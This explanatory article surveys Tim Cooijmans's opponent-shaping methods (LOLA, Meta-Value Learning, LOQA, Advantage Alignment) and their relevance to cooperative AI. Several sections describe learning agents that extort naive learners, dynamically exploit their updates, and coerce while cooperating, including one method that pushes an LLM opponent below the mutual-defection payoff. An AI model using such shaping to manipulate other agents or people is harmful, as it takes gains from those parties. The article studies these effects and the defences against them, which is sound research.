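# Tim Cooijmans's opponent shaping research and its relevance to cooperative AI and multi-agent safety

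## Why self-interested learners defect, and what cooperative AI asks of them

Tim Cooijmans is a machine learning researcher who did his doctorate at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, from 2016 to 2023. He co-authored three methods that can lead self-interested learning agents to cooperate: Meta-Value Learning (2023), LOQA (2024) and Advantage Alignment (2025). All three are forms of opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how another agent learns and influences that learning to its own benefit. His ML Anthology bibliography page lists him as first of three authors on the workshop version of Meta-Value Learning, third of four on LOQA and third of seven on Advantage Alignment.

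In his CV, Cooijmans describes himself as interested in "the dynamics of learning systems". Much of his earlier work was on recurrent neural networks and on models that generate music. He says he moved to multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn from rewards in each other's presence, because gradient descent fails there and he thinks the failure "can teach us something about learning in general". Gradient descent is the standard method of making small changes to a model's parameters in whichever direction most improves its objective. The CV is undated, lists nothing after 2024 and does not mention AI safety. Other researchers make the link to safety because they worry about what happens when many independently built agents meet.

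### One round and many

The simplest place to watch the failure is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
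| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting gains a player one point whatever the other player does, scoring 0 rather than −1 against a cooperator and −2 rather than −3 against a defector. It also lowers the other player's score by two points. If both defect, each therefore scores −2, when both could have scored −1 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Researchers call a situation a social dilemma when each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

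In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds, so a player can punish defection. The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose each round counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates gets −1 every round, for a total of −1/(1−γ). A player who always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a total of −2γ/(1−γ). Cooperating gives the higher total whenever γ is above one half. At 0.96, the value Foerster and colleagues used, the total is −25 for always cooperating and −48 for always defecting.

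In the repeated game, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, but so are two players who always defect. The game has infinitely many equilibria, and nothing in its rules picks out a good one. The one the agents reach depends on how they learn.

### What a naive learner misses

A naive learner improves its own expected return step by step and treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners 50 times and found that they learned to defect regardless of what had happened in the previous round. Their average payoff was −1.98 per round, almost exactly that of permanent mutual defection. Foerster and colleagues describe this as consistent with Sandholm and Crites (1996), who studied the same game with agents that learn a value for each action.

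The payoffs explain the result. Suppose an agent's opponent cooperates with probability p after the agent cooperates and with probability q after it defects. Cooperating now lowers the agent's payoff by one point but raises the chance that the opponent cooperates in the next round by p − q, and the opponent's cooperation is worth two points whatever the agent does. If the agent's later moves stay the same, it gains by cooperating only if 2γ(p − q) is greater than 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.96, the gap between p and q has to exceed about 0.52. Tit-for-tat has a gap of 1, well above this threshold. A randomly initialised policy (the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions) responds only weakly to what the other agent did, so its gap is usually small. Both agents then learn to defect, and once both defect regardless of what the other does, neither can gain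 by making a small change to its policy.

A naive learner also has no reason to make its own policy respond more favorably to cooperation than to defection. Rewarding cooperation is useful because it teaches the other agent to cooperate, but a naive learner's objective ignores that the other agent learns. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) note in *Meta-Value Learning* that naive gradient descent finds tit-for-tat only if it starts sufficiently close to it.

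### LOLA

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, puts that missing fact into the objective. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), a later refinement of the method, credits it with introducing opponent shaping. Write θ1 and θ2 for the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V1 and V2 for their expected returns. A naive agent 1 climbs V1(θ1, θ2). A LOLA agent climbs

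V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), where Δθ2 = η · ∇θ2 V2(θ1, θ2).

Here Δθ2 is the change agent 2 would make to its policy if it were a naive learner with step size η, and ∇θ2 is the gradient, the direction of change in θ2 that most raises the return. Zhang and Lesser had already predicted the opponent's next step and learned a best response to it. The new idea was to treat that step as dependent on θ1, so that agent 1 can alter it.

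To first order, this adds one term to the naive update:

(∇θ2 V1)ᵀ · ∇θ1∇θ2 V2.

The left factor measures how much agent 1 gains from each change in agent 2's policy. The right factor measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 learns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 2's incentive to cooperate grows with the gap between p and q in agent 1's policy, and agent 1 benefits when agent 2 cooperates. The extra term therefore rewards agent 1 for widening the gap, which amounts to rewarding reciprocity.

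In experiments with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, and 81% of their play matched tit-for-tat, compared with about 21% for naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17, still far above the naive learners' −1.98.

Foerster and colleagues also paired agents that used different learning rules, which is a more interesting test if agents from different developers are expected to meet. A LOLA agent paired with a naive one earned −1.28, and the naive agent earned −1.54. Two naive agents earned −1.99 each, and two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each. Switching to LOLA therefore raises an agent's score whichever of the two rules the other agent uses. A naive agent also does better with a LOLA partner than with another naive learner, though the LOLA agent earns more than it does. An agent that looked one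 level deeper, assuming its opponent used LOLA, gained nothing, earning −1.17 against a LOLA agent compared with the −1.04 that LOLA itself earned. This is encouraging evidence of stability, but only among learning rules that follow gradients. Foerster and colleagues leave open whether an adversary using a wider search could exploit a LOLA learner, and suspect that one could unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium.

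LOLA also led agents to cooperate, though less consistently, in the more complex Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gains one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two. Naive learners took coins of either colour indiscriminately. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate those parameters from behaviour.

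LOLA has two well-known weaknesses, one conceptual and one computational. Conceptually, it models the other agent as a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, both models are wrong. Willi and colleagues, in *COLA* (2022), call LOLA inconsistent against anything other than a naive learner. They describe its agents as "arrogant" because each assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. Earlier work had shown that LOLA can push agents away from stable fixed points, which are joint policies where learning should settle, and researchers suspected that the inconsistency was the cause. Modelling the opponent as a LOLA agent does not remove the inconsistency, because that model is wrong when the opponent makes the same assumption, and each further level of modelling has the same problem. Cooijmans and colleagues add that a LOLA agent models only the opponent's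 update, so it also treats its own policy as fixed.

The computational weakness lies in the second derivatives. The matrix ∇θ1∇θ2 V2 has an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each policy. An algorithm can avoid writing it out in full, and Foerster and colleagues call their sampling-based estimate of it efficient, but their experiments used small networks and batches of 4,000 episodes. The next level of modelling requires third derivatives, which they describe as typically difficult to estimate by sampling because the estimates vary so much.

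### What cooperative AI asks for

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field for problems of this sort, which they define as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, "to find ways to improve their joint welfare". The field takes the agents' preferences as given, whereas AI alignment tries to make a machine's preferences match those of the human it serves. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a principal and its agent, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between parties whose interests all count. Solving alignment does not solve cooperation, since two agents perfectly loyal to rival owners can still end up with −2 each.

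The paper names four capabilities that cooperation calls on:

- **Understanding** is the ability to predict the consequences of actions and the behaviour of others, including the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour.
- **Communication** lets agents share information and intentions, which gets harder as their interests diverge and lying starts to pay.
- **Commitment** is the ability to make credible promises or threats.
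- **Institutions** are the norms and rules, formal or informal, that make cooperation worth an agent's while.

The Prisoner's Dilemma helps distinguish these. Both players already know the payoffs, so better understanding or communication doesn't help them cooperate in a single round. But if one player can make a binding commitment to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other strictly prefers to cooperate. Without such a commitment, repeating the game can also support cooperation, and Dafoe and colleagues treat tit-for-tat as a self-enforcing norm. They also praise its clarity, since others can learn to cooperate with a strategy they understand. A LOLA agent exploits a similar effect without making any commitment, by moving towards a policy under which the other agent's own learning leads to cooperation.

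Yet opponent shaping has only a small place in the paper. The body text never uses the name LOLA. It mentions "opponent modeling and shaping strategies" in passing, among the challenges of building agents that teach and learn from one another. The section on teaching cites the LOLA paper as one of several "second-order gradient methods" for dealing with the fact that nobody can judge a teacher until the student has learned. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but it presents shaping as instruction, even though a LOLA agent instructs its opponent for its own gain.

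*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, sorts the ways groups of AI agents can fail into three modes. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. It covers any outcome in which some agent could have done better without leaving another worse off, including mutual defection in a social dilemma. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as price-fixing.

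The report then lists seven risk factors that can cause these failures. Three concern agents that adapt. Selection pressures in training or in the market can favour aggressive or deceptive agents. Destabilising dynamics arise when agents adjust to one another and fall into feedback loops or cycles. Problems of commitment and trust keep agents from making deals that would benefit them all, and the ability to commit also makes threats credible. The other four are information asymmetries, network effects (small changes that spread through connected agents), emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and multi-agent security.

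In the report's discussion of how to avoid conflict, Hammond and colleagues describe "opponent-shaping" as a way to affect how other agents update their strategies without paying them, and cite Foerster's 2018 paper. They cite a 2024 paper by Aghajohari, the first author of LOQA, as an example of progress on more complex games. As of February 2025, they judged that the methods were still limited to relatively simple agents and environments, with no "real transfer" to agents built on large language models. Foerster contributed to the report, so this caution comes partly from within the field.

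### Changing the reward, or changing the learner

An easier way to make agents cooperate in a laboratory is to change their rewards. Some researchers have trained agents on a shared reward, and others have added a bonus for fairness or for influencing one another. In the simplest version, each agent receives the average of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation still gives −1 and mutual defection −2, but when one agent cooperates and the other defects, both now receive −1.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does, and gradient descent alone is enough to find it.

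Such an agent does badly against one that its designers did not modify. Against a constant defector, its averaged reward is still higher for cooperating (−1.5) than for defecting (−2), so it keeps cooperating and actually receives −3 every round. Cooijmans and colleagues say that such methods may work but could achieve cooperation "for the wrong reasons". They aim for cooperation only where self-interest warrants it.

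Changing the reward is still a reasonable choice for a developer who controls every agent in the system. Hammond and colleagues report, for instance, that agents with a built-in dislike of inequality have cooperated more in simulated dilemmas. But they doubt that altering objectives will help much when private, self-interested actors build their agents independently. They are equally doubtful of any remedy that needs all agents to run the same learning algorithm, and this objection applies to opponent shaping too. LOLA's best results come from two LOLA agents. When only one agent used LOLA, the gains were smaller and unequal, and this is a better guide to what would happen if developers didn't agree on an algorithm.

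Another limitation of the self-interest standard is that it recommends cooperation only while defection has consequences. If γ is below one half, cooperating is not in a player's interest even against tit-for-tat. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if both players know which round is last, each knows that the other knows, and so on to sufficient depth, cooperation unravels backward from that round and both defect from the start. And against a player that cooperates unconditionally, defecting earns 0 every round while cooperating earns −1, so an agent that cooperates only out of self-interest will defect if it learns well.

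## Meta-Value Learning: one objective that yields both cooperation and exploitation

LOLA looks one update ahead and assumes the other agent is naive. Meta-Value Learning, or MeVa, drops both restrictions by treating learning itself as a game, which Cooijmans and colleagues call the meta-game. Its state is the two agents' current policies, and a move is a change to one's own policy. At each stage, each agent receives its expected return from playing the original game with these policies. An agent therefore does well in the meta-game if it earns a lot over the whole of learning. It may accept a poor return now if that leads the other agent to learn something useful to the first.

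### How the method works

Write x for the parameters of both policies together and f(x) for the agents' expected returns. The meta-value of x is the return now plus the discounted returns from every later stage of learning:

V(x) = f(x) + γV(x′), where x′ = x + α∇V(x).

α is the learning rate, and ∇V(x) collects the gradient of each agent's meta-value with respect to that agent's own parameters. The discount γ applies across learning updates and is separate from the 0.96 that discounts rounds within the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. At γ = 0 the meta-value is just the current return, and the agent is a naive learner. At γ = 0.95 a return 20 updates ahead still has more than a third of the weight of the current one.

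The definition of x′ removes LOLA's inconsistency because MeVa agents forecast with the same update they actually make. Two MeVa agents with accurate meta-values therefore forecast each other correctly. COLA had already made the forecast of the opponent's next update consistent, and MeVa extends this consistency to the agent's own update and all later updates.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so it can't be calculated directly. Cooijmans and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict it. They start from a random pair of policies, let the agents follow the gradient of the network's current predictions, and adjust the network at each point to shrink the difference between its prediction for x and the return at x plus γ times its prediction for x′. They then repeat this from new policies. The agents need only a first derivative of the network's output, which avoids LOLA's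 matrix of second derivatives. If the opponent uses another learning rule, it follows that rule during training, and the network learns to predict how that opponent's learning affects the agent's returns.

Following the gradient is also the best choice for an agent that picks its policy change Δ to maximize a linear approximation of its meta-value, minus a penalty of ‖Δ‖²/2α for large changes. The solution is Δ = α∇V. MeVa is therefore related to Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns the value of each action and takes the best one. The approximation is justified only if all the agents change their policies in small steps. Q-learning by independent agents has no general guarantee of convergence in such games, but Cooijmans and colleagues found that theirs converged reliably in practice.

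The closest earlier method is M-FOS, from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022). It plays the same kind of meta-game as MeVa, but its network outputs a whole new policy at each turn. M-FOS can therefore switch policies abruptly, while MeVa can only change its policy gradually.

Cooijmans and colleagues use the Logistic Game to show the benefit of looking further ahead. Each agent's policy is a single number, so a plot can show where learning leads from any starting point. The game has two stable outcomes, worth roughly 0 and 4 to each agent. An agent gains by moving towards the better one only if the other agent's number is already above zero. Naive learners end up at whichever outcome is closer. LOLA reaches the better one from slightly more starting points, and a larger look-ahead step helps little. COLA does considerably better but overshoots as its step size grows. With γ above 0.9, MeVa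 reaches the better outcome from everywhere in the area surveyed. But both agents want the same outcome, so the game tests foresight without any temptation to exploit.

### The tournament

Cooijmans and colleagues then ran a tournament on three repeated games. Each policy had five numbers, which set the probability of choosing one of the two actions in the first round and after each of the four outcomes of the previous round. For each matchup, they trained 1,024 pairs of policies for 300 updates. The table lists MeVa's average score first and its opponent's second.

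| Opponent | Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | Matching Pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −0.55, −2.00 | +0.24, −0.24 | +0.96, −0.98 |
| **LOLA** | −1.15, −1.03 | +0.30, −0.30 | −0.23, +0.14 |
| **MeVa** | −1.05 each | 0.00 each | −0.08 each |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two MeVa agents cooperate almost all the time. When a MeVa agent plays a naive learner, it scores −0.55 and the naive learner scores −2.00. Their total of −2.55 is fairly high, compared with −4 for mutual defection and −2 for mutual cooperation. But the MeVa agent gets all of the gain over mutual defection, and the naive learner does no better than the −1.99 it would have scored against another naive learner.

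In the same tournament, LOLA and a naive learner scored −1.36 and −1.38, a total of −2.74. Replacing LOLA with MeVa raises the total but lowers the naive learner's score by 0.62 points a round. A researcher who measured cooperation by total return would conclude that cooperation had improved.

Cooijmans and colleagues got these results with one training procedure, but they trained separate networks for naive, LOLA and MeVa opponents. The tournament therefore doesn't show a single trained agent recognising its opponent and adjusting.

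### Reciprocity, extortion and dynamical exploitation

Tit-for-tat is reciprocal: if the other agent always cooperates, both get −1. Extortion also rewards cooperation, but on worse terms. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, Press and Dyson discovered that a player who reacts only to the previous round can force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. With the payoffs used here, and ignoring discounting, an extortioner can enforce

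s₁ + 2 = χ(s₂ + 2), with χ greater than 1,

where s₁ is its own score and s₂ the other player's. The 2s measure each score against mutual defection. The other player can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's χ times as much, and its best reply is still to cooperate every time. If χ is 3, that reply gives the extortioner about −0.71 and the other player about −1.57. As χ grows, the scores approach −0.5 and −2. MeVa's −0.55 and −2.00 are close to that limit.

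But a fixed policy at the limit gives the other player −2 whatever that player does, so a naive learner has no reason to start cooperating. According to Cooijmans and colleagues, MeVa starts with an extortion policy that rewards cooperation, then appears to exploit the learner's updates to reach and hold the most extreme position. This is dynamical exploitation, in which an agent gains by changing its policy while the other learns.

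M-FOS does this more visibly. It plays tit-for-tat until a naive learner is cooperative enough, then alternates between an extortion-like policy and defection, which makes the learner's behaviour oscillate. When Cooijmans and colleagues reran M-FOS, it scored −0.56 and the naive learner scored −2.02. They treat a learner's score below −2 as a sign of dynamical exploitation, because a player can always get at least −2 against a fixed opponent by defecting. The learner's score is only 0.02 below that threshold, with a standard error of 0.06, so it is weak evidence on its own, and the switching is more convincing.

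Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their method, DUOS, searches for a learning rule that maximizes an agent's lifetime reward. By the end of its matches with a naive learner, DUOS cooperated in 16.4% of rounds and the naive learner in 92.9%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy held fixed from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The changes in DUOS's policy during the original matches had therefore produced the cooperation. Mutual defection gives each player 1 per round in their version of the game, and the cooperation rates imply that the naive learner was receiving at most 0.63 per round by the end of the original matches. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) also reports a case in which a language-model opponent was pushed below the mutual-defection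 payoff.

Matching Pennies isolates dynamical exploitation. One player wins a point if the two coins match and the other wins it if they differ, and whatever one gains the other loses, so cooperation is impossible. Extortion is impossible too, so any lasting gain must come from the way the opponent learns. MeVa scored +0.24 against a naive learner, which corresponds to winning about 62% of rounds, and +0.30 against LOLA, or about 65%. M-FOS gained less, with +0.20 against the naive learner and +0.19 against LOLA. LOLA models its opponent's learning, but this did not protect it here.

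In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and one who swerves loses to one who does not, but a crash is far worse for both. MeVa's +0.96 and the naive learner's −0.98 mean that MeVa almost always goes straight and the naive learner almost always swerves. A fixed policy is enough to get this result, because swerving is the best reply to a driver who never swerves. This resembles extortion, except that there is almost no joint gain to divide, since the two scores add up to −0.02, against −0.10 for two naive learners. However, LOLA beat MeVa in Chicken and, by a small margin, in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

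### Can cooperation be separated from coercion?

Dafoe and colleagues anticipated this mixture in 2020. They define coercion as trying to get something from another party through threats or force, and warn that the abilities agents need to cooperate also help them coerce. Understanding a partner reveals its weaknesses, and an agent that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats. They add that cooperation and coercion are hard to separate because cooperation often depends on punishment.

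MeVa is strong evidence for this. Tit-for-tat and extortion both work by threatening to defect, but they differ in how much of the gains from cooperation the other agent keeps. MeVa's objective doesn't refer to that share. The same term rewards an agent for teaching cooperation and for taking the gains, so a designer could not make the method safe by deleting a separate coercive term.

Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to be good overall, partly because increases in coercive skill cancel out when everyone has them, while gains from cooperation add up. MeVa's scores against itself fit this well, since two MeVa agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, break even in Matching Pennies and mostly avoid crashes in Chicken. But the argument requires the skill to be widely shared, so it doesn't apply when MeVa plays against a naive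 learner.

Shapers do not automatically cooperate with each other either. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners after training against them, but that two M-FOS agents learn to reciprocate when they train to shape each other. Lee and colleagues found that M-FOS and SHAPER, another learned shaper, kept going straight in Chicken. DUOS did not yield either, so they mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues suspect this happened because M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners. DUOS did learn to cooperate with copies of itself, in 99.8% of the final rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But during that part of training, Lee and colleagues rewarded each copy with the average of the two copies' returns. The cooperation is therefore partly a result of changing the reward, and MeVa's −1.05 is better evidence about self-interested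 agents.

### When learning awareness produces cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) helps explain when shapers come to cooperate. The paper trained agents that observe others learning over many episodes. Against naive learners, these agents developed extortion policies, even when they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, they learned to cooperate, because each one's extortion still made cooperation the other's better reply.

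Surprisingly, learning-aware agents cooperated robustly with each other in groups that also included naive agents, but stayed in mutual defection in groups without them. With no naive learners to observe, they got no information about how their behaviour changes what others learn. So at least in these experiments, learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other partly by extorting naive ones.

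This may also explain why the agents in the MeVa paper ended in mutual defection when Cooijmans and colleagues fixed γ at 0.95. They otherwise draw each agent's γ at random during training, from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, which they say helps the network tell similar policies apart. An agent with γ near 0 is almost a naive learner, and about a fifth of the draws fall below 0.1, so drawing γ at random also creates a mixed group of the kind Meulemans and colleagues found necessary. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly, but it is consistent with both.

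Looking further ahead can also hurt. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperate when they forecast a few naive updates by their opponent, but when they forecast many, each tries to extort the other and both do badly. MeVa looks far ahead and still cooperates with itself, perhaps because it forecasts what its opponent will actually do.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mechanism does not need a separate class of naive learners. Its agents use sequence models, which adapt to an opponent during a game without changing their parameters. The agents played half of their training games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which they faced. They learned to cooperate, but they learned to defect when the fixed strategies were removed or the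 opponent's identity was revealed. When Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt during a game and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. An agent that adapts within a game can therefore be exploited even if nobody updates its parameters after deployment.

The weaker partner sometimes gains. Meulemans and colleagues tested their method in a simplified version of CleanUp, a game in which two agents harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Their learning-aware agents cleaned less than their naive partners, but agents trained with the comparison methods did no cleaning at all. The learning-aware agents earned about 60% more than the comparison agents, and their naive partners earned about 40% more than the comparison agents' partners. An exploiter that benefits from a productive partner may have reason to help it, although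 this result shows only that the naive agent did better with this exploiter than with one that did no cleaning.

### What a partner can do about it

A partner can resist extortion without being a shaper itself. By the formula above, refusing an extortioner's terms lowers the extortioner's payoff by χ times as much as it lowers the refuser's. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, note that human players often refuse out of concern for fairness. They identify "unbending" strategies against which an extortioner that maximises its own payoff ends up offering an even split. A naive learner cannot resist this way, because it takes whatever small improvement is available.

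Dynamical exploitation has a different defence, which is to learn with no swap regret. Over a long run, such a learner could not have gained appreciably by replacing every use of one action with another, with the other player's moves held fixed. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, call a learner non-manipulable if an opponent can do no better than play the same static strategy in every round. For a single learner facing a single opponent, the learning algorithms that are both non-manipulable and free of regret are exactly those with no swap regret. A learner with no swap regret would stop MeVa's gains in Matching Pennies.

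In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same protection rules out cooperation. Defecting always scores one point more when the other player's moves are held fixed, so a learner with no swap regret must defect in nearly every round. This prevents anyone from exploiting it, but also from teaching it to cooperate, because it doesn't take into account how the other player's responses change which move is best. Tit-for-tat relies on learners doing so.

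Protection also gets harder with more learners. Collina and colleagues prove that several independent learners can each have no swap regret and still be manipulable as a group. They construct algorithms that prevent this, but the learners must coordinate on them and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They show that no efficient algorithm can give the group this protection in general games unless computing Nash equilibria is much easier than computer scientists believe.

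### The limits of MeVa

Like LOLA, MeVa does not preserve the Nash equilibria of the original game. Its agents stop learning when neither can raise its meta-value, rather than its current return, by a small change, so they can leave an equilibrium of the original game or settle at a point that is not one. MeVa's discount γ is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the learning rate and on how the policies and the network are parameterised.

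The method also assumes that an agent can see its opponent's parameters, both in training and while shaping. Cooijmans and colleagues reply that a developer could use MeVa in the laboratory to find good policies, then deploy them without further learning. That is reasonable for finding tit-for-tat, but a policy that no longer changes cannot exploit anyone dynamically. Hiding parameters is not a general safeguard, because DUOS exploits naive learners using only its own payoffs and the moves it observes, though so far only in small matrix games. In the Coin Game, the rule it learned was ordinary reinforcement learning with no shaping.

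Cooijmans and colleagues consider scalability MeVa's main weakness. Its network takes both agents' policies as input, which is easy when each policy is five numbers. If the policies are neural networks, they soon have too many parameters to process in batches of learning trajectories, and predicting a network's behaviour from its parameters is itself hard. They proposed, as future work, describing each policy by a "fingerprint" of its behaviour instead.

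## LOQA and Advantage Alignment: learning to reciprocate

LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness) and its successor, Advantage Alignment, influence the opponent by changing the returns it can expect from its actions. They avoid MeVa's scaling problem because they do not use the opponent's parameters.

### POLA and Best Response Shaping

When LOQA appeared in 2024, its main competitor was POLA, a refinement of LOLA introduced in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*. LOLA measures a learning step by how far it moves the parameters, so two networks that encode the same policy can learn different things. POLA instead penalises changes in the probabilities of actions. It learned reciprocity in the Coin Game with neural-network policies, but it must still simulate several of the opponent's learning steps and differentiate through them, which takes a lot of time and memory.

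Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) found in *Best Response Shaping* that this short look-ahead also leaves POLA open to exploitation. They held trained POLA agents fixed and paired them with an opponent that searched possible continuations of the game for its most profitable move. That opponent earned more by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating. The POLA agents had learned to deter an opponent that takes a few learning steps, but not one that optimises further.

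Best Response Shaping (BRS) therefore trains an agent against a "detective", a network that approximates the best response to the agent. Before each move, the detective simulates the agent playing against a random opponent after each available action, and uses the resulting returns to choose. This resembles the behavioural fingerprint that Cooijmans and colleagues had proposed for MeVa. The returns depend on the agent's policy, so the agent can learn which policy changes would make the detective respond more favourably. The search opponent cooperated fully with agents trained this way.

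BRS agents also cooperated with each other, because a separate part of their training had them play against exact copies of themselves. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game this amounts to sharing rewards. Without this self-play, the agents resembled extortioners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they defected in the first round and then copied the other player's last move, so two of them would defect forever.

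### How LOQA works

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, replaced the trained detective with an assumption: the more an action can be expected to earn the opponent, the more likely the opponent is to take it. The exact form is a softmax:

π2(b | s) ≈ exp Q2(s, b) / Σb′ exp Q2(s, b′).

Here π2(b | s) is the probability that the opponent takes action b in state s, and Q2(s, b) is its expected return from doing so. The sum runs over all the opponent's actions. The conference slides, *Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness* (2024), use an example with four actions worth 1.0, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.2 to the opponent. The softmax gives the second action a probability of about 63%. If the agent changes its own policy so that this action earns the opponent only 1.5, the probability falls to about 51%.

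A LOQA agent changes its parameters θ1 in the direction

Σt A1(t) · ∇θ1 [log π1(at | st) + log π̂2(bt | st)],

where at and bt are the two agents' actions at time t, st is the state, and π̂2 is the softmax model of the opponent. A1(t) is the agent's advantage, meaning how much better the actions at time t turned out for it than its average from that state. With only the first logarithm, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes the agent's successful actions more likely. The second logarithm changes the agent's policy so that the opponent earns more from actions that helped the agent and less from actions that hurt it. For a naive learner this part is zero.

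Suppose two agents start the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma by choosing at random. If the LOQA agent becomes more likely to defect after its opponent defects, defecting becomes less valuable to the opponent, and an opponent that learns will defect less. The LOQA agent can estimate this effect from games it has already played. The estimate needs only first derivatives and no simulation of the opponent's learning, so an update takes about as much computation as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

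In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOQA learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes. But Aghajohari and colleagues noticed that training for too long made the policy worse. Once both agents always cooperate, their games contain no defections, and the agents gradually become less likely to retaliate, which can weaken their incentive to cooperate. In the Coin Game, the researchers countered this by also training the agent against stored earlier versions of itself, which made it more cooperative with copies of itself and harder for a constant defector to exploit.

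### The Coin Game

The table gives average rewards in the standard Coin Game on a 3×3 grid. The LOQA figures come from the LOQA paper and the others from the BRS paper, which used the same grid and game length.

| Agent | Against itself | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 0.34 | −0.31 |
| **POLA** | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| **BRS** | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| **LOQA** | 0.30 | −0.05 |

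In the LOQA paper, full cooperation gives a reward of 0.35. LOQA gets most of that when it plays itself and loses little to a defector. It trained in 2 hours on one GPU, while POLA took 8. Like BRS, LOQA trains against copies of itself, but each copy learns from its own advantages. Removing this self-play made it only slightly less cooperative, so LOQA's cooperation is better evidence about self-interested agents than BRS's is.

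Larger grids make reciprocity harder to discover, because an agent must take several steps to reach a coin and retaliate. Aghajohari and colleagues trained three agents with each method on each grid size. To meet their "strong" threshold, agents had to cooperate with each other and resist an opponent that always defects. Every LOQA agent met it up to size 6, and one fell short at size 7. Every POLA and M-FOS agent failed above size 3.

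This comparison somewhat favours LOQA. Aghajohari and colleagues set the strong threshold high because LOQA scored much better on large grids, and they ran POLA and M-FOS with settings from those methods' public code, without retuning them for each grid size. The speed difference is more robust, since LOQA was at least ten times faster at reaching even the weaker thresholds, which all three methods could pass.

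LOQA cannot shape an opponent whose actions do not follow its expected returns, such as one with a fixed strategy. It also handles only a finite list of actions, and its experiments involved only two players. Advantage Alignment also works with continuous actions and more than two players.

### The Advantage Alignment formula

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, keep LOQA's softmax assumption but simplify the mathematics until shaping becomes a correction to the agent's advantage:

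A\*(t) = A1(t) + βγ · [Σk<t γ^(t−k) · A1(k)] · A2(t).

- **A1(t)** is the agent's own advantage at the current time t, and **A2(t)** is the other agent's.
- **A1(k)** is the agent's own advantage at an earlier time k, and the sum covers all times before t.
- **γ** is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which makes recent events count for more.
- **β** sets the weight of the shaping term. At β = 0 the agent is a naive learner.
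- **A\*(t)** is the corrected advantage. If it is positive, learning makes the agent's action at time t more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

The shaping term follows from the way the opponent learns. Suppose the opponent's action at time k helped the agent, so that A1(k) is positive. The agent benefits if the opponent learns to do this more often, which it will if its return afterwards is high. The agent can raise that return by helping the opponent at a later time t. The formula therefore rewards the agent for helping the opponent when the opponent's past actions have helped the agent overall, and for hurting it when they have hurt the agent.

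For example, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, a generous move might have an advantage of A1(t) = −0.3 for the agent and A2(t) = 0.5 for the other agent. A naive learner would become less likely to repeat it. If the agent's only earlier advantage was +1, one step before, the bracket is 0.9 and the shaping term is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405. A\* is then +0.105, so learning reinforces the move. If the earlier advantage was −1, A\* is −0.705, so learning discourages the move more strongly than it would for a naive learner.

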